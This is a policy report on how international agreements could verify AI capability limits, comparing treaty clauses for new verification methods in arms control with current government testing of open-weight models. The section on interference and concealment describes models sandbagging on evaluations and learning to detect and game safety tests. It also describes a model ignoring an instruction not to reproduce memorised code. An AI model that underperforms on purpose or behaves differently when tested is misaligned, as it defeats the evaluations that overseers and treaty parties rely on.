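# Verifying AI capabilities under international agreements that allow new evaluation methods

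## What a verification clause does, and why AI tests are hard to write into one

Arms-control agreements limit what their parties may build, test or use. Many also include verification clauses, which set out how each party can check on the others. Governments have written these clauses for missiles, nuclear material and test explosions. Since about 2023, a small group of researchers has been working out what they might look like for artificial intelligence, where states may want to limit a model's capabilities before anyone knows how best to measure them.

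Suppose two states promise each other not to deploy any AI model above a certain level of biological or cyber capability. They worry about models that could help someone make a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid. "A certain level" is too vague to check, so the negotiators add an annex with six tests and a maximum score for each. Both governments ratify the agreement. A year later, researchers in one of the countries publish a seventh test, which measures a skill that the first six don't. They suspect that a model the other country has deployed, which scored within the limits on all six tests, would score very high on the seventh.

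The wording of the annex determines whether anyone may run the seventh test. If it permits only the six, the government whose model is under suspicion can refuse, and the worried government can do little except propose an amendment, which needs the other's consent. If the agreement allows any sound test, the suspected government cannot refuse on that ground, but it has to accept tests it has never seen, some of which its rival may have designed to learn the model's secrets. It is not obvious which wording is better.

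A closed list is a provision that permits only the methods or equipment it names. An open-method clause permits methods that the agreement does not name, or provides a way to add them without a new treaty. The AI tests are capability evaluations, which are meant to show what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields.

The case is invented, but two papers describe similar rules. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) includes a sample rule that developers should stop training a large model once its offensive cyber capabilities reach a set level on an objective benchmark. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical rule under which the most advanced models must undergo specific tests of how far they widen access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results indicated unmanageable risk, the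 developer would have to address it, and show through further tests that it had done so, before deploying the model at scale.

No treaty in force verifies AI capabilities. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. The convention, which had 21 signatories by June 2026, aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 have no verification mechanisms either, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). For verifying capabilities, there are only proposals and many arguments by analogy with treaties on other subjects.

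### What the parties have to settle

*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, lists the usual five parts of a verification regime: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. For the two states with the annex, these parts become a series of decisions. It helps to take them in order, because a vague answer early on causes problems later.

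Verification starts from the treaty's obligations, which define what is allowed and therefore what verifiers should look for. Our two states have promised not to "deploy" certain models. That promise leaves open whether a company deploys a model when only its own engineers use it, and whether a retrained copy counts as the same model. Agreements often add what the Congressional Research Service calls collateral constraints, which are side rules that make the main rule easier to check. Examples include a ban on interfering with the collection of information, a duty to keep restricted weapons at declared sites, and a regular exchange of data. An AI counterpart would be a duty to register every model above a certain size.

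Then the parties must decide what evidence counts. At this stage they choose between a closed list and an open-method clause. Gathering the evidence is called monitoring. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines verification more broadly, as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties are complying. Much of the information in nuclear arms control comes from national technical means (NTM), which are tools such as satellites, aircraft and listening posts that a state owns and operates itself. A state would run most of these for intelligence even without a treaty.

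The need to keep verification methods current was recognized before the AI literature took it up. The UNIDIR handbook warns that verification is only as good as its tools and has to keep up with advances in monitoring technology as military technology advances. In 1988, the UN Disarmament Commission agreed on a set of verification principles, one of which calls for procedures to review whether a verification system is still adequate, on a timetable where possible. Such a review can find that a method is out of date, but it does not by itself authorize the use of a new one.

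A state needs access to collect evidence that it cannot gather from outside. The classic form of access is the on-site inspection, a visit of limited length by an inspection team to an area or facility. Negotiators tend to limit these visits with detailed rules. Under the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors who wanted to check the number of warheads on a missile had to give at least 16 hours' notice before arriving in the country. They could make ten such visits a year, with no more than two to any one base, and their hosts could put a fitted cover over the warheads to hide the design. Negotiators accept such limits largely because access is reciprocal. Each side would like to see everything the other has, but knows that it will have to grant the same access in return. The same applies to an open-method clause, since a state that wins the right to bring new tests must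 expect the other side to bring them too.

Someone then has to judge whether a party has complied, because scores or photographs rarely settle the matter. Treaty language has gaps, and the evidence has uncertainties that analysis cannot remove. The Congressional Research Service therefore treats evaluation as a political process more than a technical one, and concludes that verification is "almost always a matter of judgment". In treaties between two powers, each government judges the other, but when there are many parties, an agency may do the checking and pass suspicious cases on. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

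The final step is responding to a breach. The injured state can raise the matter privately or in the treaty's dispute body. If that fails, it can change its own forces to offset the violation or leave the agreement. How quickly the evidence arrives matters a great deal here. The United States has in the past called a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, verification fails if a dangerous model stays in use for two years while diplomats argue over a test, even if they eventually agree.

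### New weapons and new ways of checking

After an agreement is signed, somebody may invent a weapon that the text does not describe, or a better way to check on the weapons it does describe. These two possibilities are easy to confuse because both call for language about the future. The United States and the Soviet Union provided for both in 1972, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and its accompanying agreed statements.

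The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) limited defences against long-range missiles. Article II defined such a defence as a system to counter those missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. The word "currently" shows that the negotiators expected other hardware. A laser that could replace an interceptor would be an example. They covered such hardware in Agreed Statement D, a side text in the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). If either side created systems based on "other physical principles", with components that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, the two governments would discuss specific limits on them under Article XIII and agree on those limits under Article XIV.

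Article XIII set up the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body in which the two governments could raise questions about compliance and consider changes to the treaty. Amendments under Article XIV had to be ratified, as the treaty itself had been. According to the US Department of State, the treaty barred the deployment of systems that used new types of basic components to do the job of the existing ones, so the parties had to negotiate over an unforeseen weapon before either could deploy it.

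In two texts dated the same day, the two governments required joint agreement on new weapons but not on new instruments of observation. Article XII told each party to use the national technical means "at its disposal", consistently with international law, and the treaty does not list those means. If one side had launched a satellite with a sharper camera in 1980, it could have used the satellite to count launchers without the other's permission.

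The seventh test in the opening case is a new method of this sort. It measures biological or cyber capability, which the two states have already agreed to limit. If a model were dangerous in a field the agreement doesn't mention, the states would face a problem much more like the one in Agreed Statement D. A better test would not solve it, because the agreement would set no limit in that field to test against. The rest of this report covers unforeseen methods.

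New verification methods are harder to separate from new obligations for AI than they were for missiles. A sharper camera doesn't change the number of launchers a treaty permits. But suppose an annex forbids deploying any model that scores above 40 on a particular cyber test. The test is both the measuring instrument and the parties' only definition of what they are limiting, so replacing it with a harder test, or adding a second one, may change the limit itself. The inspected party could then object, with some justification, that its rival is presenting a new obligation as a new method, and that the change should be treated as an amendment.

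Drafters can avoid the objection by stating the limit in words (for instance, no model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen) and treating every test as evidence of whether a model exceeds it. A new test then changes only the evidence. But with each new test, the parties must argue again over how high a score amounts to "substantial help". No wording seems to avoid both the objection and these repeated arguments, though stating the limit in words at least allows for better methods.

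### Checking chips and checking capabilities

Most detailed proposals for AI agreements avoid this problem by limiting what goes into a model, usually compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to set a compute threshold. A violation becomes possible above that amount of compute, so inspectors must account for every collection of chips that exceeds it. Negotiators can set the threshold as a total number of arithmetic operations or as a rate per second.

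Compute is well suited to inspection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the reasons: advanced AI requires it, it fills large buildings that are fairly easy to monitor, states can withhold it, and inspectors can measure it. Production is also concentrated, with TSMC alone making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Inspection is still not easy. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They also note that satellites find data centres reliably only above about 10 megawatts, or very roughly 10,000 high-end chips; smaller sites are harder to distinguish from other buildings.

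These are problems of finding the chips and getting honest access to them. Once inspectors have that access, the choice of instrument matters little. The parties need to agree on which chips count and how to add up different kinds of arithmetic, but they can do that in advance. Two teams with different meters should then reach about the same figure for a training run, and if they do not, at least one has made a mistake.

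The weakness of a compute limit is that compute is only a proxy for risk. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat the size of a training run as a proxy that works only some of the time. They expect that states may also have to look at later stages, such as further training and the compute a model uses when it runs. Koopmanschap and Barten add that dangerous capabilities may come to need less compute over time. A threshold that catches every worrying model when an agreement is signed could therefore miss some a few years later. These problems make it appealing to limit capabilities directly, as the two states in the opening case did.

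An inspector cannot count a capability, so an evaluator gives the model tasks and infers from its behavior what it could do in other circumstances. The inference depends on the tasks and on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing time or extra training that the evaluator uses to bring out the model's full ability. For example, the same model could look harmless on a cyber test made up of multiple-choice questions about software flaws and alarming on one that gives it a working computer, a network to attack and two days, even if both tests were scored correctly. A high score on the hands-on test is fairly direct evidence of skill, but a low score on either test could mean that the model lacks the skill or that the evaluator failed to draw it out.

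Doubts about a missile can usually be settled independently. If a satellite picture is unclear, an inspector can open the silo. AI has no good equivalent yet. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that many properties of advanced models are hard to verify directly, even for the people who built them, because the techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not reliable enough to prove anything to an outside party. Evaluators can therefore only compare one test with another. For this reason, and because AI tests go out of date quickly, a closed list is much riskier for capabilities than for chips.

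Scher and Thiergart write that when one country evaluates another's model, the inspectors must have the correct model, the process must be secure for both sides, and the evaluation must be effective. They see at least a rough engineering path to each of the first two requirements. They are more pessimistic about the third because the science of evaluations was in its early stages when they wrote, and they thought evaluations might be unable to measure many important properties even if the first two requirements were met.

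Estimates of how soon AI verification might work mostly concern the engineering. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about the computations in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. An inspecting state could then confirm that a particular test had run on a particular model and produced a particular score, but it still would not know whether the test was worth running. Baker and colleagues likewise note that even with solid proof that a model stayed below some number of training operations, or below some score on a risk evaluation, somebody still has to show separately that the rule addresses the danger it was written for. Most of that work consists of choosing the threshold for a compute limit, or the tests for a capability limit. If an agreement has a closed list of tests,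 the negotiators have to finish choosing them before they sign.

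## Methods each state chooses for itself

Article XII of the 1972 ABM Treaty lets each party decide how to watch the other and sets two rules for the party being watched. This is the oldest open-method clause, and later negotiators copied it. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center finds similar language in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the 1979 SALT II treaty on long-range missiles and bombers, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the START treaties that followed.

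### The three parts of Article XII

The first part is the instruction to use the national technical means "at its disposal" in ways consistent with generally recognized principles of international law. The phrase "at its disposal" sets no date, so it covered a new satellite as soon as the satellite reached orbit, and the owner did not have to describe it to anyone. The restriction is legal rather than technical. The Soviet Union came to tolerate a camera in orbit but never accepted the same camera on an aircraft in its airspace.

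Under the second part, neither party may interfere with the other's technical means, as long as those means comply with the first part. The third part forbids deliberate concealment that impedes verification by those means, but it does not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could presumably continue to do so, but adding a roof to hide them from satellites would be a breach.

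The treaty never defines national technical means, and neither do the agreements that borrowed the term over the next decade. *Technology and politics*, a mid-1980s chapter published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls this surprising, since the same negotiators defined far more obscure terms in meticulous detail. The United States avoided a definition because some of its tools were not well known. A full list would have revealed them, while a partial list might have left the omitted tools unprotected. The Soviet Union never explained its reasons. American negotiators guessed that it did not want to endorse US listening posts in third countries, which the United States would have insisted on including.

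The vague wording worked well for satellites, partly because the two governments had already stopped arguing about them. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and at first called satellite photography illegal too. It dropped the objection in 1963 without saying why. SIPRI thinks the most likely reason is that Soviet officials had realized how useful their own satellites would be. It probably helped that US officials refused to discuss their satellites in public from 1961 until 1978, which spared Moscow some embarrassment. Article XII therefore protected a practice that both sides already relied on, and better cameras only improved that practice.

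If the term is left undefined, however, a party can refuse to recognize a tool as a legitimate technical means and deny that it has any protection. Soviet writers also had a reservation about satellites. A 1979 article on space law argued that observation from space became unlawful once it went beyond monitoring a treaty and gathered other intelligence, but a camera cannot record only what is relevant to a treaty. Such objections mattered little for satellites, which are hard to attack without starting a crisis, but a great deal for radio signals.

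### The telemetry dispute

A missile on a test flight radios measurements such as its speed, position and engine state back to its engineers. A rival with suitable antennas can record this data, called telemetry, as the United States did from land, sea and space. American analysts could use it to work out a missile's throw-weight, roughly the load it can carry, which SALT II limited. The data also helped them estimate the missile's accuracy, which SALT II did not limit but military planners badly wanted to know.

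In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began encrypting its telemetry after learning through espionage how much American satellites could pick up. Hiding a missile field from a satellite takes elaborate camouflage, but an engineer can easily make a radio signal unreadable by combining it with a one-time key. SIPRI suggests that this difference helps explain why satellite photography became accepted and telemetry interception did not.

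In a common understanding attached to the SALT II treaty, negotiators tried to settle how each party could transmit telemetry from its missile tests. Each could use any method, including encryption, but neither could deliberately deny telemetric information "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". The rule also covered other ways of denying information, such as recording the data on a tape inside the missile and recovering it later, or sending it in a narrow beam to the state's own ground stations.

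The word "impedes" was open to dispute. The Soviet Union held that verification should collect only what a treaty's provisions required, so it could defend encrypting data that bore only on missile accuracy. The United States could not read the encrypted channels, so it could not easily show that they held throw-weight data. Naming the measurements it needed would have shown Moscow which signals it could intercept and interpret. SIPRI concludes that the two governments had approved both interception and encryption, with only a poorly defined test for telling acceptable encryption from unacceptable encryption. In January 1984 President Reagan included encryption in a list of alleged Soviet violations that he sent to Congress. The legal basis for the charge was also weak, because the United States had never ratified SALT II.

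Article X of the 1991 START treaty ended the argument by requiring each party to broadcast all the telemetry from its flight tests of long-range ballistic missiles. It banned encryption, jamming, narrow-beam transmission and storing data in capsules for later recovery, with limited exceptions set out in a protocol. After each flight, the testing party had to hand over recordings and the information needed to interpret them. Each side disclosed a good deal of data on matters the treaty did not limit, and in return neither had to prove that a particular channel was relevant.

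Throughout the dispute, the United States was free to use any antenna it liked, but this helped little while it could not read the signal. Letting a state choose its own methods works only if the inspected party must keep the signal readable. A general ban on concealment was not enough to establish this obligation for telemetry, so the START negotiators had to address each way of hiding it separately.

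### The objection from states with fewer tools

The United States and the Soviet Union could leave methods open because each had many of its own. Most states do not have many, and this caused a dispute during the negotiation of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which was concluded in 1996 but has not entered into force. The CTBT has a shared network of seismic and other stations whose data go to every party, and negotiators disagreed about what to do with evidence from outside that network.

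According to a US government analysis of the treaty hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, some states wanted to exclude national technical means altogether and opposed using the resulting information to request an on-site inspection. They feared that the states with the most satellites and sensors would use them in a discriminatory way. This fear is reasonable, because a state without satellites can face an accusation based on pictures it cannot check, and it cannot collect similar pictures of its accuser.

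The United States refused to give way and won its main point, so a party to the CTBT may request an inspection based on data from the shared network, from national technical means or from both. But the permission is weaker than in the 1972 ABM Treaty, which told each party to use its technical means. The CTBT says only that no party shall be precluded from using information obtained by them. The doubters also added a phrase requiring respect for the sovereignty of states. The United States thinks the phrase adds nothing to existing international law, though the doubters presumably disagreed.

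The CTBT bans interference with national technical means, so a party may not destroy, blind or jam them. It also preserves each state's right to protect sensitive sites and activities that have nothing to do with the treaty. The paragraphs on national technical means contain no ban on concealment like the one in Article XII. (New technologies for the shared network itself go through a separate procedure, which needs the parties' agreement.)

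In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for such clauses in a database of 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015, compiled by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. During a research sprint in April 2026, they counted 10 clauses against interference with national technical means and 7 bans on concealment, all of them in bilateral treaties. They infer that a multilateral AI treaty protecting such means would be something new.

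That inference is too strong. The CTBT has many parties and a non-interference rule, and Krepon finds another such rule in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The count probably depends on how the database classifies each provision. Still, the broad pattern is plausible, since two rivals with comparable tools have an obvious bargain to make that a hundred unequal states lack.

### Testing a rival's released models

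*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies the term "national technical means" to AI and lists five methods: satellite and infrared imagery, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. All five are ways of finding data centres or large training runs, and none measures what a model can do.

For some models, though, a state can measure capability without a treaty or anyone's permission. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the models. A foreign government can run such a model on its own computers and give it any test, including a new one it has kept secret, and the developer may never learn what the test was.

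The United States already assesses foreign AI models by methods it chooses itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is responsible for assessing what it calls "adversary AI systems". This work is not verification, because no agreement limits the models CAISI tests, but the procedure would be much the same. In September 2026, CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Irregular, a security research firm, and Anthropic, an American competitor of Z.ai, each tested the model with their own simulated attacks.

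CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on the previous model, shows the design of such a test most clearly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI finished its assessment on July 8. Its staff downloaded the weights from a public website and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, so they sent no questions to Z.ai's service. They used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. To check their setup, they reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. They then ran public and private tests, some of which appear here with scores in per cent.

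| Test | Subject | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning known software flaws into working attacks | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Yes | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

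GLM-5.2 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Some of that difference may come from PortBench being harder. But a developer can also train a model on material from a public test, deliberately or by accident, and CAISI describes PortBench as uncontaminated. Z.ai had placed the model roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. In this case, the freedom to use an unannounced test changed the result considerably.

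Elicitation also affected the scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on those tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same model on its own cyber tasks and put it 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The institute says it probably underestimated the model slightly because it made no special effort to draw out the model's full ability. An inspecting party that wanted to prove a violation would have to make that effort, and could even retrain the model if it had the weights.

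When a model is available only as an online service, the evaluator has much less control. The operator can also read the questions that arrive, so a secret test may not stay secret for long. In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a few days before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a selection of cyber tests because of the way the model was hosted. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 for GLM-5.2. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21 on the same benchmark earlier that month, so even a public test can give different scores for the same model. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The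 estimate of its overall cyber ability rested on ExploitBench alone and was therefore less certain than those for other models.

### What these tests cannot reach

This kind of testing covers only what a developer chooses to release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. Foreign governments could not test the weights during that time, and a longer delay could hide much more. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own cyber test, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5. A foreign evaluator who downloads K3.1 Pro can measure only the weaker version.

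A test of released models therefore gives a lower bound on what a country's developers can build. That may be enough if the agreement limits only publicly released models. If it also covers models that a company or an army uses internally, these tests miss the most worrying cases, and testing those requires the owner's cooperation and a secure method. Results from released models also do little to reassure a suspicious government. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, yet many people in Washington still worry about an advantage that the benchmarks do not capture.

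The method is also unequal, because American companies have largely offered their strongest models only through their own services, so China cannot examine them as CAISI examined GLM-5.2. CAISI also ran its capability tests on American models with some safeguards switched off, which is access a rival government could hardly expect. The states that objected during the CTBT talks worried about who owned the best instruments. For AI, the bigger inequality may be in what each side leaves open to inspection, which makes the country that publishes more the more exposed. Chinese negotiators could fairly ask why an agreement should protect this method before American companies offer comparable access.

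### Interference and concealment in AI

No agreement defines interference or concealment for a model, so the rules have to come from analogy. Attacking the computers that run another state's tests would be interference under any definition. Blocking accounts on a public service because they belong to foreign evaluators looks a lot like jamming. However, a company may have ordinary security reasons for closing an account, and the evaluators may have hidden who they are.

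Concealment is harder to define. A developer could recognize evaluators on its service and secretly send them to a weaker model. It could not do this with published weights, since everyone downloads the same file, but it could train the model to do badly on anything that resembles a test. Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, and it would give even an evaluator with full access a misleading score. A model may also behave differently under test without being trained to do so. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never detecting that they were being tested to detecting it nearly as often as American models. A ban on deliberate concealment might not cover behavior that nobody intended.

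Hidden reasoning is the closest equivalent to encrypted telemetry. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can help an evaluator see how a model reached its result. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, and warned that a test that records only success could miss this. But developers have a commercial reason to hide the steps, because rivals can train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes obscured reasoning as another obstacle for Chinese laboratories that try distillation.

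A rule modelled on SALT II would let developers hide their models' reasoning unless this "impedes" verification, and the parties would probably argue over that word, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. A rule modelled on START would require developers to give the other parties' evaluators the full reasoning, whatever their motive for hiding it from customers. This would be clearer, but it would give competitors the material that developers wanted to protect. The parties to START accepted a similar loss when they handed over data that bore on their missiles' accuracy. It is unclear whether AI companies, or the governments that depend on them, would do the same.

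The parties would also have to decide whether a developer may stop publishing weights. Article XII did not require changes in current practices, and by that standard a company that had always kept its models closed could continue to do so. A company that had published its weights for years and stopped after the agreement came into force would be a harder case, especially if it had a good reason. The reason might be a law. In October 2026 China proposed controls on the export of AI technology for generating malware and finding software flaws. If a similar rule covered the weights of capable models, foreign evaluators would lose access to them, and the developer could truthfully say that it had concealed nothing.

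## Methods added later by an agency or commission

A state can watch its rival with any satellite it can launch, but it needs permission to take a new instrument into the rival's enrichment plant. Several agreements let a standing body give that permission after the treaty is in force. The body may be an agency with its own inspectors and technical secretariat, or a consultative commission where the parties' delegates meet. These agreements differ a good deal in how easily the inspected state can block a new method and how long the method takes to come into use.

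### Environmental sampling after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works under agreements that mostly follow a 1972 model, known as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 74 of the model lists what inspectors may do during a visit, ending with the use of "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible". This open-method clause includes almost no procedure. A method must have been demonstrated, but the clause names no one to approve it.

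In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting. Inspectors had been largely limited to agreed points in the facilities Iraq had declared. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) traces the reforms that followed. In April 1993 the agency's advisers recommended several measures, including environmental sampling. Enriching uranium or extracting plutonium leaves minute particles on walls, soil and plants, which a laboratory can often use to identify the kind of work done nearby. Inspectors only need to wipe a surface or collect some leaves or a bottle of water.

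Germany doubted that sampling was reliable, Britain doubted its value over long distances, and even the United States, which supported it, wanted more field tests. In late 1993 the agency's secretariat started Programme 93+2, a two-year study of the technical, financial and legal sides of sampling and other measures, and ran field trials in 12 countries. In February 1995 it concluded that sampling at or near a nuclear site could be a powerful way to check for undeclared work there, but left open whether sampling was feasible at longer range.

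The secretariat then sorted its proposals by legal basis. Part 1 contained the measures that it believed existing agreements already allowed, and Part 2 contained those that needed new authority. Sampling fell into both parts. Inspectors could take a smear inside a declared plant, because they already had the right to be there and paragraph 74 covered the technique. They needed a new agreement to take the same smear in a factory that the state had not declared, because paragraph 74 did not give them access to new places.

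An AI agreement would probably face the same distinction between new methods that use existing access and those that require more. If evaluators may already put questions to a model, they need no further access to use a new set of questions. A test that involves retraining the model is more like a request to inspect another building.

The split let the agency move much faster. In June 1995 the Board of Governors, the 35-state body that oversees the agency, took note of the plan to begin with Part 1 and urged states to cooperate. States did not have to ratify anything. By August 1996, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996), the agency had collected baseline samples at enrichment plants and at hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. It had also equipped a special laboratory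 and expected to have trained about 100 inspectors by the end of September. The first baseline samples came about five years after the discoveries in Iraq.

Part 2 required a new legal instrument. A committee of member states negotiated a Model Additional Protocol between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved it in May 1997. The model binds a state only after that state concludes its own protocol with the agency. Rosenthal and colleagues count 85 non-nuclear-weapon states that had done so by March 2009. Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico, each with more than one nuclear facility, had not. States are still joining one at a time. The IAEA reports that protocols entered into force for Timor-Leste and for Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in the year to June 2025.

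### Who can refuse the agency's next method

The secretariat's early drafts of the protocol kept the wording of paragraph 74 on new methods. Many governments now thought it too loose, because inspectors would be visiting places with no nuclear material and "other objective measures" could mean untried techniques. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in the second volume of the same history, trace the argument through the committee's records. Six states, among them Algeria, Belgium and Egypt, wanted the state concerned to agree to each new method. Germany proposed that the Board approve new methods. The United States preferred the secretariat's wording and pointed out that the Board had approved new technologies only twice under the older agreements.

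The states that wanted a veto had several reasons. Slovakia worried that unfamiliar equipment might harm public health or damage property. Algeria, Egypt and Iran argued that a government has to know a technique before it can trust the results. Syria and Brazil thought their own laws might forbid some methods. The secretariat and Germany opposed a veto for each state because they wanted uniform treatment, and the agency would end up using a method in one country but not in another. Greece and New Zealand opposed even Board approval because it would burden the Board with technical detail and slow the inspectors down.

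Article 6 of the protocol follows Germany's proposal but adds a requirement to consult the state. It permits the techniques it names and, after those consultations, "other objective measures" of demonstrated feasibility "the use of which has been agreed by the Board". Belgium had pressed for the consultations because the Board might make a decision while Belgium had no seat on it. Germany explained that "agreed" meant "reviewed without objection", and no state disputed this. The Board therefore considers a method once, for general use, and need not take a formal decision. If a member objected, the Board could presumably settle the matter by vote. The inspected state can argue against the method but cannot veto it.

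A stricter rule applies to places the state has not declared. Inspectors may collect samples there and, if the results leave a question open, may look around and use radiation detectors. Any other method needs the state's agreement, so the state can veto it in the kind of place where it would hide a weapons programme.

A procedure like Article 6 would help the two rival states with the seventh test. The suspected government could explain to a board why it thought the test unsound, and the board could still approve the test. But both governments would have to accept the board's other members, because two states alone have no third party to outvote either of them.

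The committee gave wide-area environmental sampling a separate article. Inspectors using this method collect samples at many points across a region to look for a nuclear facility whose location they do not know. China objected that no one had established the method's feasibility, and Mexico wanted full confidence in its effectiveness first. European governments doubted it would be useful in Europe, where rivers cross several borders and neighbouring countries have different amounts of nuclear industry. Germany suggested including the method in the protocol but holding back its use. Article 9 requires a state to give access for wide-area sampling. However, the agency may not seek that access until the Board has approved the technique and "the procedural arrangements therefor", and the agency has consulted the state.

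Belgium asked whether a binding text should contain provisions whose full implications nobody knew. The United States answered that legal texts often provide for future possibilities, and the secretariat added that the wording would avoid the need for a later amendment. Britain, Belgium and Spain wanted the text to list conditions such as cost-effectiveness. The committee left these conditions out, though the Board could still consider them.

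Nearly thirty years later, the article appears to be unused. In 2010 Rosenthal and colleagues still described a proposal to the Board as a future step, and there is no public sign of an approval since. Even with the Board's approval, the U.S. Code's *Application of national security exclusion to wide-area environmental sampling* bars the United States from permitting the method at a location on its territory unless the President first reports to Congress that it is necessary for detecting undeclared activities in a non-nuclear-weapon state. The President must also find that it will not expose places or information of direct national security significance. As a nuclear-weapon state, the United States accepted the protocol with a national security exclusion that most parties do not have.

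### "Modern technologies" in the Iran deal

The 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in which Iran limited its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions, contains a much shorter clause. Iran agreed to let the IAEA use electronic seals, instruments that measure the enrichment of uranium as it flows through a plant's pipes, and other "modern technologies" that the IAEA had approved and certified. The agency could therefore choose and approve a new technology without asking a commission of the parties. The clause tied these technologies to internationally accepted IAEA practice, so Iran would have had some ground for refusing an instrument that the agency used nowhere else.

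Iran accepted this wording under unusual pressure. The UN Security Council's terms, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reproduces, linked the end of earlier Council measures to a report from the IAEA that Iran had taken the agreed steps. Because Iran needed that report, it had a strong reason not to dispute the agency's instruments. The deal was also a political commitment rather than a ratified treaty, which made it easier both to conclude and to abandon. The United States left in 2018 and Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring in 2021, so there were only a few years in which anyone could have tested the open phrase.

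### Open Skies and the digital camera

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) let its parties fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and take pictures. Article IV originally allowed only four categories of sensor: optical cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and one kind of radar. Optical cameras could show detail no finer than 30 centimetres on the ground, and radar no finer than three metres. Every sensor had to be commercially available to all the parties, so no state could bring a secret instrument.

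The negotiators expected the list to change, so they let the Open Skies Consultative Commission approve new categories and better sensors. They agreed in Article X that such updates "shall not be deemed to be amendments to this Treaty", so even the 30-centimetre limit could change without any parliament's approval. But the commission decided by consensus, which Article X defines as "the absence of any objection by any State Party", so each of the 34 members had a veto.

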